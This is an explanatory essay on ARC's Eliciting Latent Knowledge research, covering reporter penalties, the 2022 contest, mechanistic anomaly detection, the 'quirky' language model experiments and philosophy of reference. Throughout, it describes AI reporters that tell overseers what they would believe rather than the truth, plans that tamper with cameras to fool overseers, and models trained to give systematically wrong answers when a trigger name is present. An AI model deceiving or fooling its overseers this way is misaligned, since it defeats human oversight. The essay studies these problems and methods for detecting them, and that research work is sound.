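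They expect messiness to change the scale at which a method fails, but not whether it eventually fails. As a caricature, a method that works on Bayes nets with up to $10^9$ parameters might work on real networks with up to $10^{12}$, if only a small part of each network behaves like a single Bayes net. They also tried other simple test cases and found similar counterexamples.

This reply justifies using Bayes nets to reject a method that is supposed to work for every predictor. It gives less reason to think the method would fail on the networks people actually build, which may have helpful regularities that the breaker's example lacks.

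A commenter on the contest announcement thought the human simulator might be harder to learn than the diagrams suggest. In principle someone could print out an AI's Bayes net and study it, but nobody knows what a human's looks like. However, a network that can predict what people will say must already have learned something that does a similar job to a human's Bayes net.

Another complaint is that ARC rejects a method after finding a single case in which it fails, however unlikely. Astral Codex Ten concedes that many of the counterexamples will seem "speculative or nitpicky or bizarre". ARC replies that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. Working on paper also lets researchers reject many methods in the time it would take to implement one.

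Those are good reasons to look for a method that always works, but not to expect every other method to fail. Many computing problems have no known method that is fast on every instance, although programs solve typical instances easily. Christiano and colleagues themselves think a combination of imperfect methods could plausibly work in practice for ontology identification. They are much more pessimistic about large models that have learned to run their own optimisation procedures.

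The most hopeful objection, which ARC also finds plausible, is that ordinary training may produce the direct translator anyway. The predictor has already computed what is happening, so the natural way to answer a question may be to put that into words rather than to calculate what a person would think. The tie in the table doesn't count against this, because it shows only that both reporters get the same training score. The outcome depends on which of the two gradient descent tends to find, and experiments are a better way to learn about that than a game on paper.

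*ELK prize results* discusses a version of this hope that it describes as common among machine-learning researchers. If a model is honest early in training, when translation is easy, it may stay honest because each later step needs only a small correction. ARC's counterexample uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. Some groups of cells, called gliders, move across the grid as a unit. A predictor might first calculate every cell and later also reason about gliders.

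At that point, the small corrections are no longer enough. The direct translator needs a new part for gliders, even if the predictor relies on them only slightly at first. If a human simulator would be simpler to add, training might add that instead. The resulting reporter would translate the predictor's information about cells, but simulate a person instead of translating its information about gliders. It would be harder to catch than a pure human simulator, because many of its answers to difficult questions would be honest. But the counterexample assumes that translation is more complicated than simulating a person, and the researchers who expect honesty to persist could reasonably dispute that.

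### The 2021 forecasts and the contest

In December 2021, Christiano put the chance that the problem has a worst-case solution at about 50%. He gave a 25% chance of progress within a year that would qualitatively change the outlook. His co-authors had different views, but as a group they were optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards clearly understanding why the problem is hard.

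The contest ran in January and February 2022, with prizes of \$5,000 to \$50,000. To win, a proposal had to survive all the counterexamples ARC had published, but it didn't have to solve the problem. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a post by one of the entrants, says that the contest was mostly a way to find researchers for ARC, which then consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu. ARC's announcement says a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute.

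The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people submitted 30 distinct proposals in the first round, and eight of them shared \$70,000. By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes, plus 24 honourable mentions of \$1,000 each, for a total of \$274,000. Excluding the honourable mentions, the average prize was about \$7,800. The largest was \$20,000, so nobody won the \$50,000 that ARC had offered for an idea that was new to it and seemed especially promising or hard to break.

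The main families of proposals covered about 90% of the entries, and ARC had a counterexample to each family. ARC said that several entries contained ideas new to it, but that most explored approaches it had also considered. It is hard to call this the major change that Christiano gave a 25% chance. The result fits better with the more modest hope of learning why the problem is hard, since people working separately kept reaching similar ideas and difficulties. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had all started from ARC's report and its list of counterexamples.

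The 50% estimate had no deadline, and the contest couldn't settle it. A failed search doesn't prove that no solution exists, and the counterexamples from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) rule out only particular methods. ARC later published a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, the assumption that quantities are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. ARC described this formalisation as an open problem central to its approach to eliciting latent knowledge.

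The approach has critics. In a discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a commenter who had returned to ARC wrote that the organization had much clearer answers to most of the questions in 2026 than in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

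## Favouring the honest translator, or doing without a translation

Since better labels may never separate the direct translator from the human simulator, Christiano and colleagues also considered five ways to penalise a reporter for how it calculates its answers. In each case, training minimises

$$\text{loss on the labelled answers} + \lambda \times \text{penalty},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If both reporters fit the labels perfectly, the total is lower for the one with the smaller penalty, however small $\lambda$ is. The builder therefore needs a penalty that is always smaller for the direct translator, and the breaker needs a predictor for which it isn't.

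### Penalising length

One option is to penalise a reporter's complexity, which is roughly the number of bits needed to write it down. One might expect this penalty to favour a direct translator, because it needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, whereas a human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world and a procedure for reasoning with it.

The breaker replies that the simulator's length depends on the human, while the translator's depends on the predictor. ARC's report gives an example from the Game of Life, with a predictor that models every cell. The people in the example see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and think in terms of a few types of object. An object of type D, for example, has five live cells and moves diagonally. It is a glider, though nobody there has ever seen its individual cells.

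Suppose someone asks for the probability that a type D object will be at a certain place and time. The direct translator has to know the pattern of cells that makes up a glider, and adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern appears there. The human simulator works out which counts people would see and repeats their reasoning about objects, so it doesn't need the pattern.

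The following numbers are invented for illustration. People recognise 50 types of object, a pattern covering $n$ cells takes $n$ bits to write down, and people's beliefs and reasoning take 100,000 bits. The translator is then $50n$ bits long.

| Cells covered by each pattern | Direct translator (bits) | Human simulator (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (enough for a glider) | 450 | 100,000 |
| 400 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
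| 2,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000,000 | 100,000 |

Beyond 2,000 cells, the penalty favours the dishonest reporter. The simulator might also get longer as objects get larger, but the argument still holds if it grows more slowly. This is plausible because the description "it moves diagonally" is the same length for an object with a million cells as for one with nine.

The builder could train a separate reporter for each question. A translator for type D objects alone would need only $n$ bits, while a simulator would still need most of the human model. With the numbers above, the two would be equally long at 100,000 cells instead of 2,000, so the penalty would work for larger predictors but still fail beyond that size.

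Christiano and colleagues give a similar example about counting the people in a room. A predictor might represent the room as rigid bodies, molecules, atoms or fields, and each more detailed level could require a longer definition of a person. They admit that this couldn't continue indefinitely, since the physical world has finite complexity. The argument also depends on large patterns having no short description, but one sentence can describe a chequerboard of a million cells. The counterexample therefore shows how the penalty could fail, but not how large a real predictor would have to be for that to happen.

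### Penalising slow answers and late information

The human simulator has to reason through a person's model of the world to answer each question, whereas the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. A penalty on computation time would therefore favour the translator, but if the predictor is large enough, the translator can be slower than the simulator. Suppose the simulator takes $10^9$ steps per question, and the translator has to check one in every thousand of the predictor's nodes. The translator takes $10^8$ steps if the predictor has $10^{11}$ nodes, which makes it ten times as fast as the simulator, but $10^{10}$ steps if the predictor has $10^{13}$ nodes, which makes it ten times as slow.

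However, a larger predictor also does more reasoning that the translator can reuse. If the training questions were hard enough, the simulator would have to repeat much of this reasoning, and the translator might need less computation than the simulator however large the predictor became. Suitable questions are difficult to find. For example, the simulator would struggle to work out what an encrypted message means, but the predictor couldn't do it either, so the translator would have no answer to reuse. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that some set of questions would work, and they considered this penalty more promising than the one on complexity.

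Another penalty depends on which of the predictor's variables a reporter uses. The predicted footage is the last thing the predictor computes, so it is suspicious if a reporter needs the footage to locate the diamond. Suppose a robber covers the camera with a fake picture at 1:00 and takes the diamond at 1:20. At 1:50 the picture tears and the owner notices. If the predictor works through events in order, the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor reaches 1:20, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor reaches 1:50, because its answer depends on what the owner will believe.

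The penalty would therefore count all the computation behind the variables a reporter reads. It would also count the reporter's own computation, since a reporter could otherwise read only the inputs and redo the predictor's work itself.

The breaker then imagines a more careful robber, who tampers with the camera at 1:00 so that it always shows a diamond. The robber will take the real one at 1:20, but only if nobody can find out. At 1:00 it's uncertain whether the theft will happen, but certain that the owner will think the diamond is safe. A reporter could save time by answering "yes" as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be there or that the owner will think so. This shortcut gives the right answer in every case that people can label correctly, so the penalty favours it if it ever saves time in training.

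### Penalising reporters that work with any predictor

A direct translator works only with the predictor it was built for. To tell whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which would produce gibberish in a predictor where those nodes meant something else. A human simulator only has to find the footage and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents these in the same way. ARC's fourth penalty therefore rises with the number of predictors for which a reporter gives plausible answers. Nobody can count these predictors directly, so the proposed algorithm searches for a simpler predictor that the reporter would work equally well with.

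A dishonest reporter can avoid this penalty by including a description of one particular predictor. It simulates a human if it is given that predictor and outputs nonsense otherwise. It then works with only that predictor, and the only disadvantage is that the description makes the reporter longer.

That description may be short even if the predictor is enormous. The Game of Life has three rules: a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three, and every other cell is dead at the next step. If a predictor based on these rules took 5,000 bits to describe, the dishonest reporter in the last row of the table would grow from 100,000 bits to 105,000, still far below the translator's 50 million. The penalty is more promising if the predictor takes many more bits to describe than the reporter does, which Christiano and colleagues think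 is the typical case.

### Comparing answers across cases

The last penalty is for answers that are individually plausible but don't fit together. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which the vault's plan repeatedly accesses one part of the camera's memory. The predictor correctly puts the chance that this leads to successful tampering at 49%, while people would guess 1%. Both put the chance that the vault really stops the robber at 1%. The table shows the answers the two reporters would give in 10,000 such cases. The diamond looks safe in about 4,950 of them.

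| What the reporter says | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| There was tampering | 4,900 | about 2,500 |
| The diamond is safe | 100 | about 2,500 |
| Both | 49 | about 25 |
| Both, if the two were unrelated | 49 | about 620 |

When the diamond looks safe, a person would consider real safety and tampering equally likely explanations. The human simulator divides the cases evenly between them and rarely reports both, because either is enough to explain the footage. People could notice this pattern across many cases and penalise it without knowing the truth about any one of them.

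The breaker's reporter adjusts the human simulator's answers until the suspicious pattern disappears. To do this, it needs information about the direction in which people are wrong about the footage. A much smaller model than the predictor might be enough to provide this, which would avoid running the huge predictor many times. If the human's model has size $N$ and the predictor has size $10^{12}N$, a model of size $2N$ could reveal many of the human's errors with little computation.

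Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise the consistency checks alone would determine the truth. But cheating might be too slow to be worthwhile, and they say this part of their argument is far from conclusive. After considering all five penalties, they were no longer sure whether the problem had a fundamental difficulty or only a series of technical ones.

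The counterexamples also deal mainly with one penalty at a time. In practice, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as problematic if any of them reported tampering. A human simulator would raise an alarm only when a person would, so a reporter that raises one when a person wouldn't is probably translating, even if no other reporter does. This reasoning would fail if training rewarded reporters for disagreeing or for giving alarming answers. Adding reporters would also add false alarms.

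### Explaining why the camera shows a diamond

In 2021, ARC was most excited by its vaguest approach, which was to penalise a reporter if its answers fit ordinary human beliefs for the wrong reason. Both the direct translator and the human simulator give answers that fit these beliefs, for example that a dropped object usually falls. The direct translator's answers fit because the predictor represents falling objects, while the human simulator's fit because it searches for a story that a person would find consistent. To penalise only the human simulator, researchers would need to trace why a reporter's answers fit.

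The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), a post by Christiano, applies this idea to the predictor itself and drops the reporter. It starts with a trusted set of cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there. In these cases, the predictor produces a very specific pattern in which millions of pixels form an image of a diamond, several cameras agree about it from different angles, and it stays the same from frame to frame. Researchers look for an explanation $\pi$ of how the predictor's weights produce this pattern. If a new plan leads to a similar picture, they check whether $\pi$ still explains it, and reject the plan if it doesn't.

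For example, suppose the predictor simulates physics. In the trusted cases, the picture stays the same because light reflects off atoms whose arrangement is stable. Now suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture still doesn't change, but only because the robber designed the fake to reflect light the same way. The atoms didn't stay where they were, so $\pi$ no longer applies.

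Even a perfect copy, with every atom in the right place, would be an anomaly. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances aren't strong enough to move them. Here there was a huge disturbance, and the arrangement was the same afterwards only because someone had carefully restored it.

More generally, let $f(x)$ measure some property of the model's output on input $x$, such as whether a diamond will appear, and let $\mathbb{E}[f]$ be its average over the trusted cases. For a new input $x^*$, the method measures how much of the difference $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ the normal explanation accounts for. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas this method should raise an alarm only when the model handles an input abnormally, whether or not the input itself is unusual.

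The main attraction is that nobody has to find the diamond in the predictor or define it in the predictor's terms. Another example in the post uses a Game of Life grid with sensors at (25, 25) and (75, 75). In every trusted case, the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, because a glider has travelled from one to the other. But two separate gliders could hit the sensors with the same timing. A successful detector would flag this coincidence without a concept of a glider or a definition of "the same glider".

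The overseer learns much less from an anomaly detector than from a translation. A direct translator could reveal that the diamond is in a robber's pack, whereas an anomaly detector indicates only that the picture has an unusual cause, so the overseer has to investigate or reject the plan. The overseer also can't use the detector to answer a question without trusted cases in which appearance and reality agree.

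### What counts as an explanation

Nobody yet has a suitable definition of an explanation. A mathematical proof would be too strict a standard, because a complex network's weights don't strictly guarantee that a diamond present now will still be there a minute later. ARC wanted a weaker kind of argument that starts from the presumption of independence and changes if someone points out a connection. Researchers would then need a way to find such an argument for a real network. In 2022 Christiano thought there was a good chance that finding one would be impossible.

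The explanation also can't be too broad or too narrow. "The cameras usually show a diamond" would cover the robber's fake as well as a real diamond, while an explanation that mentions light from a particular lamp would stop applying when someone changed the bulb. New but honest plans are a greater worry. The owner wants the vault to find defences that people wouldn't have thought of, and these may protect the diamond in ways that never occurred in the trusted cases.

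False alarms matter because tampering may be rare. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 tampers with the camera, and that a detector catches every such plan but also flags 1% of honest ones. It would raise about 100 false alarms for every true one. An owner who could reject every flagged plan would be safe, but an owner who had to investigate each one might soon start to ignore the alarms.

### Quirky language models

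Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested simple methods for reading out the truth and for detecting anomalies. They trained language models to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes if it contained the name Bob. They trained 96 of these "quirky" models, eight on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions.

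Bob's mistakes follow a rule. In the addition questions, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he says that 23 + 45 = 78 is true and 23 + 45 = 68 is false. When the question is whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he just checks whether the second contains a word such as "not" or "never".

To imitate an overseer who can label only easy cases, the researchers trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, in prompts with Alice's name, and tested them on the hardest quarter, in prompts with Bob's name. Since Alice is always right, a probe could fit its training data by tracking either the truth or what the model was about to say. This is similar to the tie between ARC's two reporters, but here the researchers could see whether the probes tracked the truth or the model's answer.

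They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen true statement than to a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average when tested against the truth on his hard questions, while one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87 on her hard questions. The best method trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, recovering 75% of the gap between those two scores. When it didn't have to generalise from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89%.

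These probes therefore mostly tracked the truth rather than the model's output, but this depended on the layer. Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, while some on later layers followed the model's upcoming output. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as it could on questions like those in its training data, a rule an overseer could apply without knowing about Bob. On science questions, the best method recovered only 40% of the gap.

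For anomaly detection, the researchers combined the outputs of the probes at every layer into a list $x$. They calculated the average $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of this list over Alice's easy questions, and then measured how far each new case was from the average:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}.$$

When each value is a single number, $d$ is its distance from the average in standard deviations. If the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a new value of 4 has $d = 4$. The best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95.

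### Anomaly detection with more names

Every trusted prompt behind that result contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well just by noticing that the name was missing. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tried to fix this by replacing Alice and Bob with 16 names of each kind. The trusted cases used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other 12 and 12 Bob-like ones. For one standard detector on Mistral 7B, an open language model, the change lowered the scores on many sets of questions, often by a lot, and raised them only for modular addition.

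They also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model. The table shows the average AUROC across the detectors they tried, on sets of questions where both models had learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name.

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Population of a city | 0.91 | 0.49 |
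| Positive or negative review | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic, but on the other questions they sometimes did no better than guessing. The population questions were a particularly unfair test, because the correct answer was always yes in the easy cases and always no in the hard ones. But an overseer would face similar shifts, since hard cases usually differ from easy ones in more than difficulty.

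A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose the scores for the two kinds of prompt form bell curves of equal width, and a detector has to catch 90% of the Bob-like prompts. With an AUROC of 0.95, it would also flag about 15% of the Alice-like ones. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would flag about 43%. When detectors had only trusted cases to learn from, the best average was 0.76 for Llama and close to 0.85 for Mistral. The detectors did better when they could also learn from unlabelled test cases, but that doesn't help an overseer who has to catch the first theft.

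Most of these detectors measured whether activations were unusual. They didn't look for an explanation, in ARC's sense, of why the model gave its answer. Johnston and colleagues came closer by estimating how the answer would change if they altered each of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. On average this worked no better. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, from Johnston and Belrose's research group, EleutherAI, reports that none of its newer methods consistently beat detectors that used only activations. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports that the distance between the activations for Alice and Bob best explained a detector's performance, and that these activations were closer together in Llama. The experiments are discouraging for simple detectors, but they don't test whether an adequate explanation would do better.

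### Why planted errors are easier to find

Quirky models are a much easier case than ontology identification. Everyone involved understands the question of whether 23 + 45 = 68, and the researchers know the answer, so they can label data for a probe and check its output on Bob's questions. They couldn't do either for a concept that people lack.

The training also makes the truth easy to find. The model has to give the right answer in half the prompts, so training strongly favours representing whether a statement is true in a form the model can use directly. A predictor that only has to predict the footage may represent the diamond's location in a roundabout way, or spread it over many variables. Bob's errors are also simple. People wrote his rules in their own terms, and a single name in the prompt determines whether the model follows them. A translator for such a model would be about as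 short as the one for a nine-cell glider.

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt. They recovered it both by methods that used only the model's outputs and by examining the model's internal workings. But the secret was an ordinary word, so anyone who saw it would recognise it as a possible answer.

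Christiano made a similar point about his own proposed tests, such as the one with two gliders. He expected them to be easy as tests of eliciting latent knowledge, because he saw little reason why a human simulator would be easier to learn than a direct translator. He still thought they were worth trying with anomaly detection, where a method that solved them might also work in harder cases.

### ARC's current programme

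ARC has since moved further from translation. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a more specific goal, which is to estimate how often a model's output would be catastrophic without waiting for it to happen in tests. Suppose that a detector $C$ labels an output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise, and that the model $M$ receives inputs $x$ from a distribution $D$. The quantity to estimate is

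$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[C(M(x))].$$

Testing random inputs works badly if catastrophes are rare. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$. One could estimate the three factors with about three million samples, whereas finding a single catastrophe by chance would take about $10^{18}$. But if the analysis is wrong and the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion.

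The analysis would take the form of an explanation $\pi$, as in anomaly detection. This explanation could be as long and as incomprehensible to people as the network itself, provided an algorithm could use it. ARC contrasts this with most research on the inner workings of networks, which aims for explanations that people can understand, even if they are only partial.

ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Write $M_\theta$ for the model and the detector together, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The conjecture says that for every choice of weights there is an explanation $\pi$, not much longer than $\theta$, from which an estimator $G$ can achieve

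$$\big(G(\theta, \pi, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$$

in about the time it takes to test $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs. This is the accuracy that random testing would typically give. In this form the conjecture is too easy to satisfy, because $\pi$ could simply state the answer. ARC's full version therefore requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

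The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC hasn't formally defined. Roughly, it may not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a rough analysis puts a network's average output at 0, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs out of $2^n$. Random testing would suggest an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give $100/2^n$ unless $\pi$ included a reason for the output to be the same on other inputs. This is useful if a model might behave well in tests and badly afterwards.

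Matching random testing wouldn't be enough to estimate the probability of rare catastrophes. If the true probability is one in a million, 10,000 random tests have a typical error of about one in 100,000, ten times the probability itself. ARC hopes an estimator that can match random testing on every network will do far better on trained ones, because these have more structure to exploit.

Most progress so far has been on simple cases. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), the newest post on the organisation's site in late September 2026, describes an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network. The algorithm estimates a network's mean output more efficiently than random testing does, on average over networks with random weights. The organisation has also launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms for such networks.

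Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that random ones lack. ARC plans to watch training and record this structure as it appears, partly because someone could in theory scramble a finished network so thoroughly that nobody could work out how it operates. But the 2026 post says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into a better estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

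Mechanistic anomaly detection is now an optional part of the plan and "mostly on the back burner". The author says nobody has managed to state the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture and that he can't begin to explain how it would work, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

Without a translation, ARC still needs a detector that neither people nor the model can fool. Suppose the detector, $C$, judges the SmartVault's plans by their predicted footage. A plan that showed the camera a recording of the diamond would count as safe, so a perfect estimator could correctly assign zero probability to an alarm even if the vault always lost the diamond. The 2026 post treats the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good as a real technical problem, and says the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what to align an AI to.

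## Miasma, diamonds and replaced chairs: when the overseer's terms fit badly

In the SmartVault examples, the question "Is the diamond still there?" nearly always has a definite answer, and the difficulty is getting the reporter to give it. Other questions have no definite answer, because the overseer's concept doesn't correspond exactly to anything in the world. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and an AI whose model contains viruses instead. Suppose ten guests fall ill after a party, and the overseer asks whether there was miasma in the room. Answering "yes" seems to endorse a false theory, but answering "no" would suggest that the air had nothing to do with their illness.

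ARC would want the AI to say yes, because the overseer uses "miasma" to explain why people who gather in one place fall ill together, and something real does cause this pattern. If a bioterrorist had instead looked up the guest list and poisoned all ten, the overseer would see the same pattern and might blame miasma. The answer should then be no, because the usual cause of such outbreaks played no part. Both answers would also lead to sensible actions. An overseer who heard "yes" might open the windows, which helps against an airborne virus, while one who heard "no" would look for another cause.

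ARC wouldn't reject a training method just for getting miasma wrong, because the concept is too vague to support many unambiguous claims. Its example of a chair is clearer. The AI represents constantly changing fields, while the overseer thinks of solid objects that persist. If the overseer asks, "Is this the chair I was sitting on a minute ago?", the AI should say yes, even if nothing in its model persists for a minute. For the overseer, "the same chair" explains why the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05.

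Now suppose someone swapped the chair for an identical one at 7:05. The explanation "it looks the same because nothing has happened to it" would be plainly false. If someone instead replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute, people could argue about whether it was still the same chair, but that explanation would be just as false. The overseer therefore learns more by asking why the chair looks the same than by asking whether it is the same chair.

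### Asking why things look as they do

ARC applies this rule generally. The overseer has an ordinary explanation for what the camera shows, and the AI's answers should distinguish that explanation from other histories that would produce the same footage. If the footage shows happy people, the ordinary explanation is that the AI kept them safe, they went on with their lives, and a working camera recorded them. But the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, or at actors trained to look happy. Or the original people might be there, but with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. A moving picture could show almost anything, so it would show ordinary life only because somebody made sure of it.

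The AI doesn't have to explain what really happened, which may involve technology the overseer couldn't understand. ARC would accept "it just happened by chance" as an answer, as long as the AI doesn't give the ordinary explanation when it is false. Mechanistic anomaly detection later applied much the same test without requiring an answer in words.

The rule also helps with objects that have no clear definition. Suppose an AI has to put a strawberry on a plate and builds one from scratch. ARC doesn't expect a correct answer to "Is that really a strawberry?", since nobody has decided which arrangements of atoms count. But an overseer who wants an ordinary strawberry can ask where it came from. If it came from a plant, the overseer can ask where the plant came from, and so on back to an undisputed strawberry plant that was alive before the AI did anything unusual.

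In another example, Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain altered the electrical field in a neuron. ARC would accept "randomness" as the explanation, because Alice doesn't expect a better one and the machines are no more mysterious to her than the chemistry of a normal neuron. But suppose she asks for the capital of France, and a machine that has replaced part of Bob's brain makes him say "Paris". It would be wrong to say he answered because he learned it at school. Alice would explain his answer by his memory, even if she has no idea how memory works, and that explanation would be false.

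ARC's goal, which it calls narrow elicitation, is for the AI to correctly answer questions that already mean something to the overseer, whenever the answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. The AI doesn't have to settle matters of definition or teach new concepts. The overseer may also have no way to ask about some important events.

### What "dephlogisticated air" referred to

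Historians of science face a similar problem when they translate theories that turned out to be false. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. Joseph Priestley claimed that when a metal forms from its calx (the powder now called an oxide), it absorbs phlogiston from the air and leaves "dephlogisticated air", which he said was better than ordinary air. Phlogiston doesn't exist, but Priestley had collected and breathed a real gas, oxygen. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* reports that even the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who thinks the evidence eventually defeated phlogiston, grants that the phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's rival theory initially fitted the observations about equally well. At that stage, the two theories came close to an ontology mismatch.

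Some philosophers doubt that one can translate between such theories at all. Paul Feyerabend's *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962) gives the example of impetus, an inner force once thought to keep a moving object going. Suppose a 2 kg ball crosses empty space at 3 metres per second. Its impetus is 2 × 3 = 6. In Newton's physics the ball's momentum is also 6, but momentum isn't a force. The force on the ball is 0, because an object needs no force to keep moving at a constant speed. So no Newtonian concept has both the size and the role of impetus, and Feyerabend concludes that a better theory replaces the old concepts rather than translating them.

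Kitcher's *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change* (1978) traces this kind of conclusion to the assumption that a translator needs a dictionary with one entry per word. No single entry works for "dephlogisticated air". If it always means "air without phlogiston", it refers to nothing, so Priestley's reports of his experiments are about nothing. If it always means "oxygen", his theoretical explanations become strange claims about oxygen.

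Kitcher's solution is to make reference depend on what led the speaker to use the term on each occasion. Priestley was referring to oxygen when he described what it was like to breathe the gas in his vessel, but to nothing when he used the term for whatever remains once phlogiston has left the air. Kitcher calls the various ways a term can pick something out its "reference potential", an idea he also used in a paper on conceptual change (1982).

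The same approach works for miasma. "There was miasma at the party" can be a true statement about infected air, while "miasma is a vapour from rotting matter" is false. A translator that replaced "miasma" with "virus" everywhere would turn the second statement into the confusing claim that a virus is a vapour from rotting matter. Kitcher also requires a translation to be informative. A reader of Aristotle learns nothing from being told that a word refers to whatever Aristotelians used it to refer to. Likewise, a reporter that defined miasma as whatever the overseer would call miasma would be a human simulator.

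Historians have to guess from Priestley's writings what prompted each use of a word. With an AI, researchers could look for the cause directly, for example by checking whether the activations behind the word "diamond" in an answer depend on the stone or on a picture of it. This should make Kitcher's method easier to apply to the AI's terms. But "miasma" is the overseer's term, and nobody can examine the overseer's brain in the same detail. The AI would have to infer what prompted the question or ask the overseer.

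Two other philosophers give reasons to think that a badly fitting term does limited harm. Papineau (1996) argues that the definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise, but that this normally doesn't matter because it doesn't usually make the terms' reference unclear. For example, it may be unclear whether a diamond on the threshold is "in the vault", but a diamond in another country clearly isn't. Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, argues that the phlogiston theory was partly right about the world's causal structure, and that whether its terms referred isn't the key question. ARC similarly holds that the cause of the chair's appearance matters more than whether the word "same" applies to the chair.

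### Rabbits and rabbit parts

W. V. Quine raised a deeper doubt about translation in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist learning a language unrelated to any other. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in a rabbit's life", since these are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts.

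To find out whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit part", the linguist could point to a rabbit's ear, then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the linguist must first translate the local expression for "the same as". If it might mean "belongs to the same rabbit as", a yes is consistent with either translation. According to an encyclopaedia entry, *Quine Willard van Orman 1908*, Quine thought that many complete but mutually incompatible translations could each fit everything speakers are disposed to say.

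Quine thought an unstated rule leads linguists to choose "rabbit", and *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes it. They assume that a short expression probably refers to a lasting, fairly uniform object that moves as a whole against a contrasting background. ARC's penalty on a reporter's length is a similar preference, since both are ways to choose between translations that fit the data equally well.

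Researchers who can look inside a network have evidence that Quine's linguist lacked. They could see whether the network keeps one variable for the rabbit from frame to frame or creates a new one each time, and whether changing that variable alters its later predictions. A single persistent variable would be a good reason to prefer "rabbit" to "rabbit stage". But Quine held that only speech dispositions could settle questions of meaning, so he wouldn't have accepted that evidence from inside the speaker reveals a further fact about meaning.

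There is also a way to reinterpret a network's variables that no inspection could rule out. Take any function $f$ that pairs each object with a different one, such as everything in the universe except that object. Reinterpret each name $a$ as referring to $f(a)$, and each property $P$ as a property $P^*$ such that

$$P^*(f(x)) \text{ is true exactly when } P(x) \text{ is true.}$$

Every statement that was true before is still true, and none of the network's calculations has changed.

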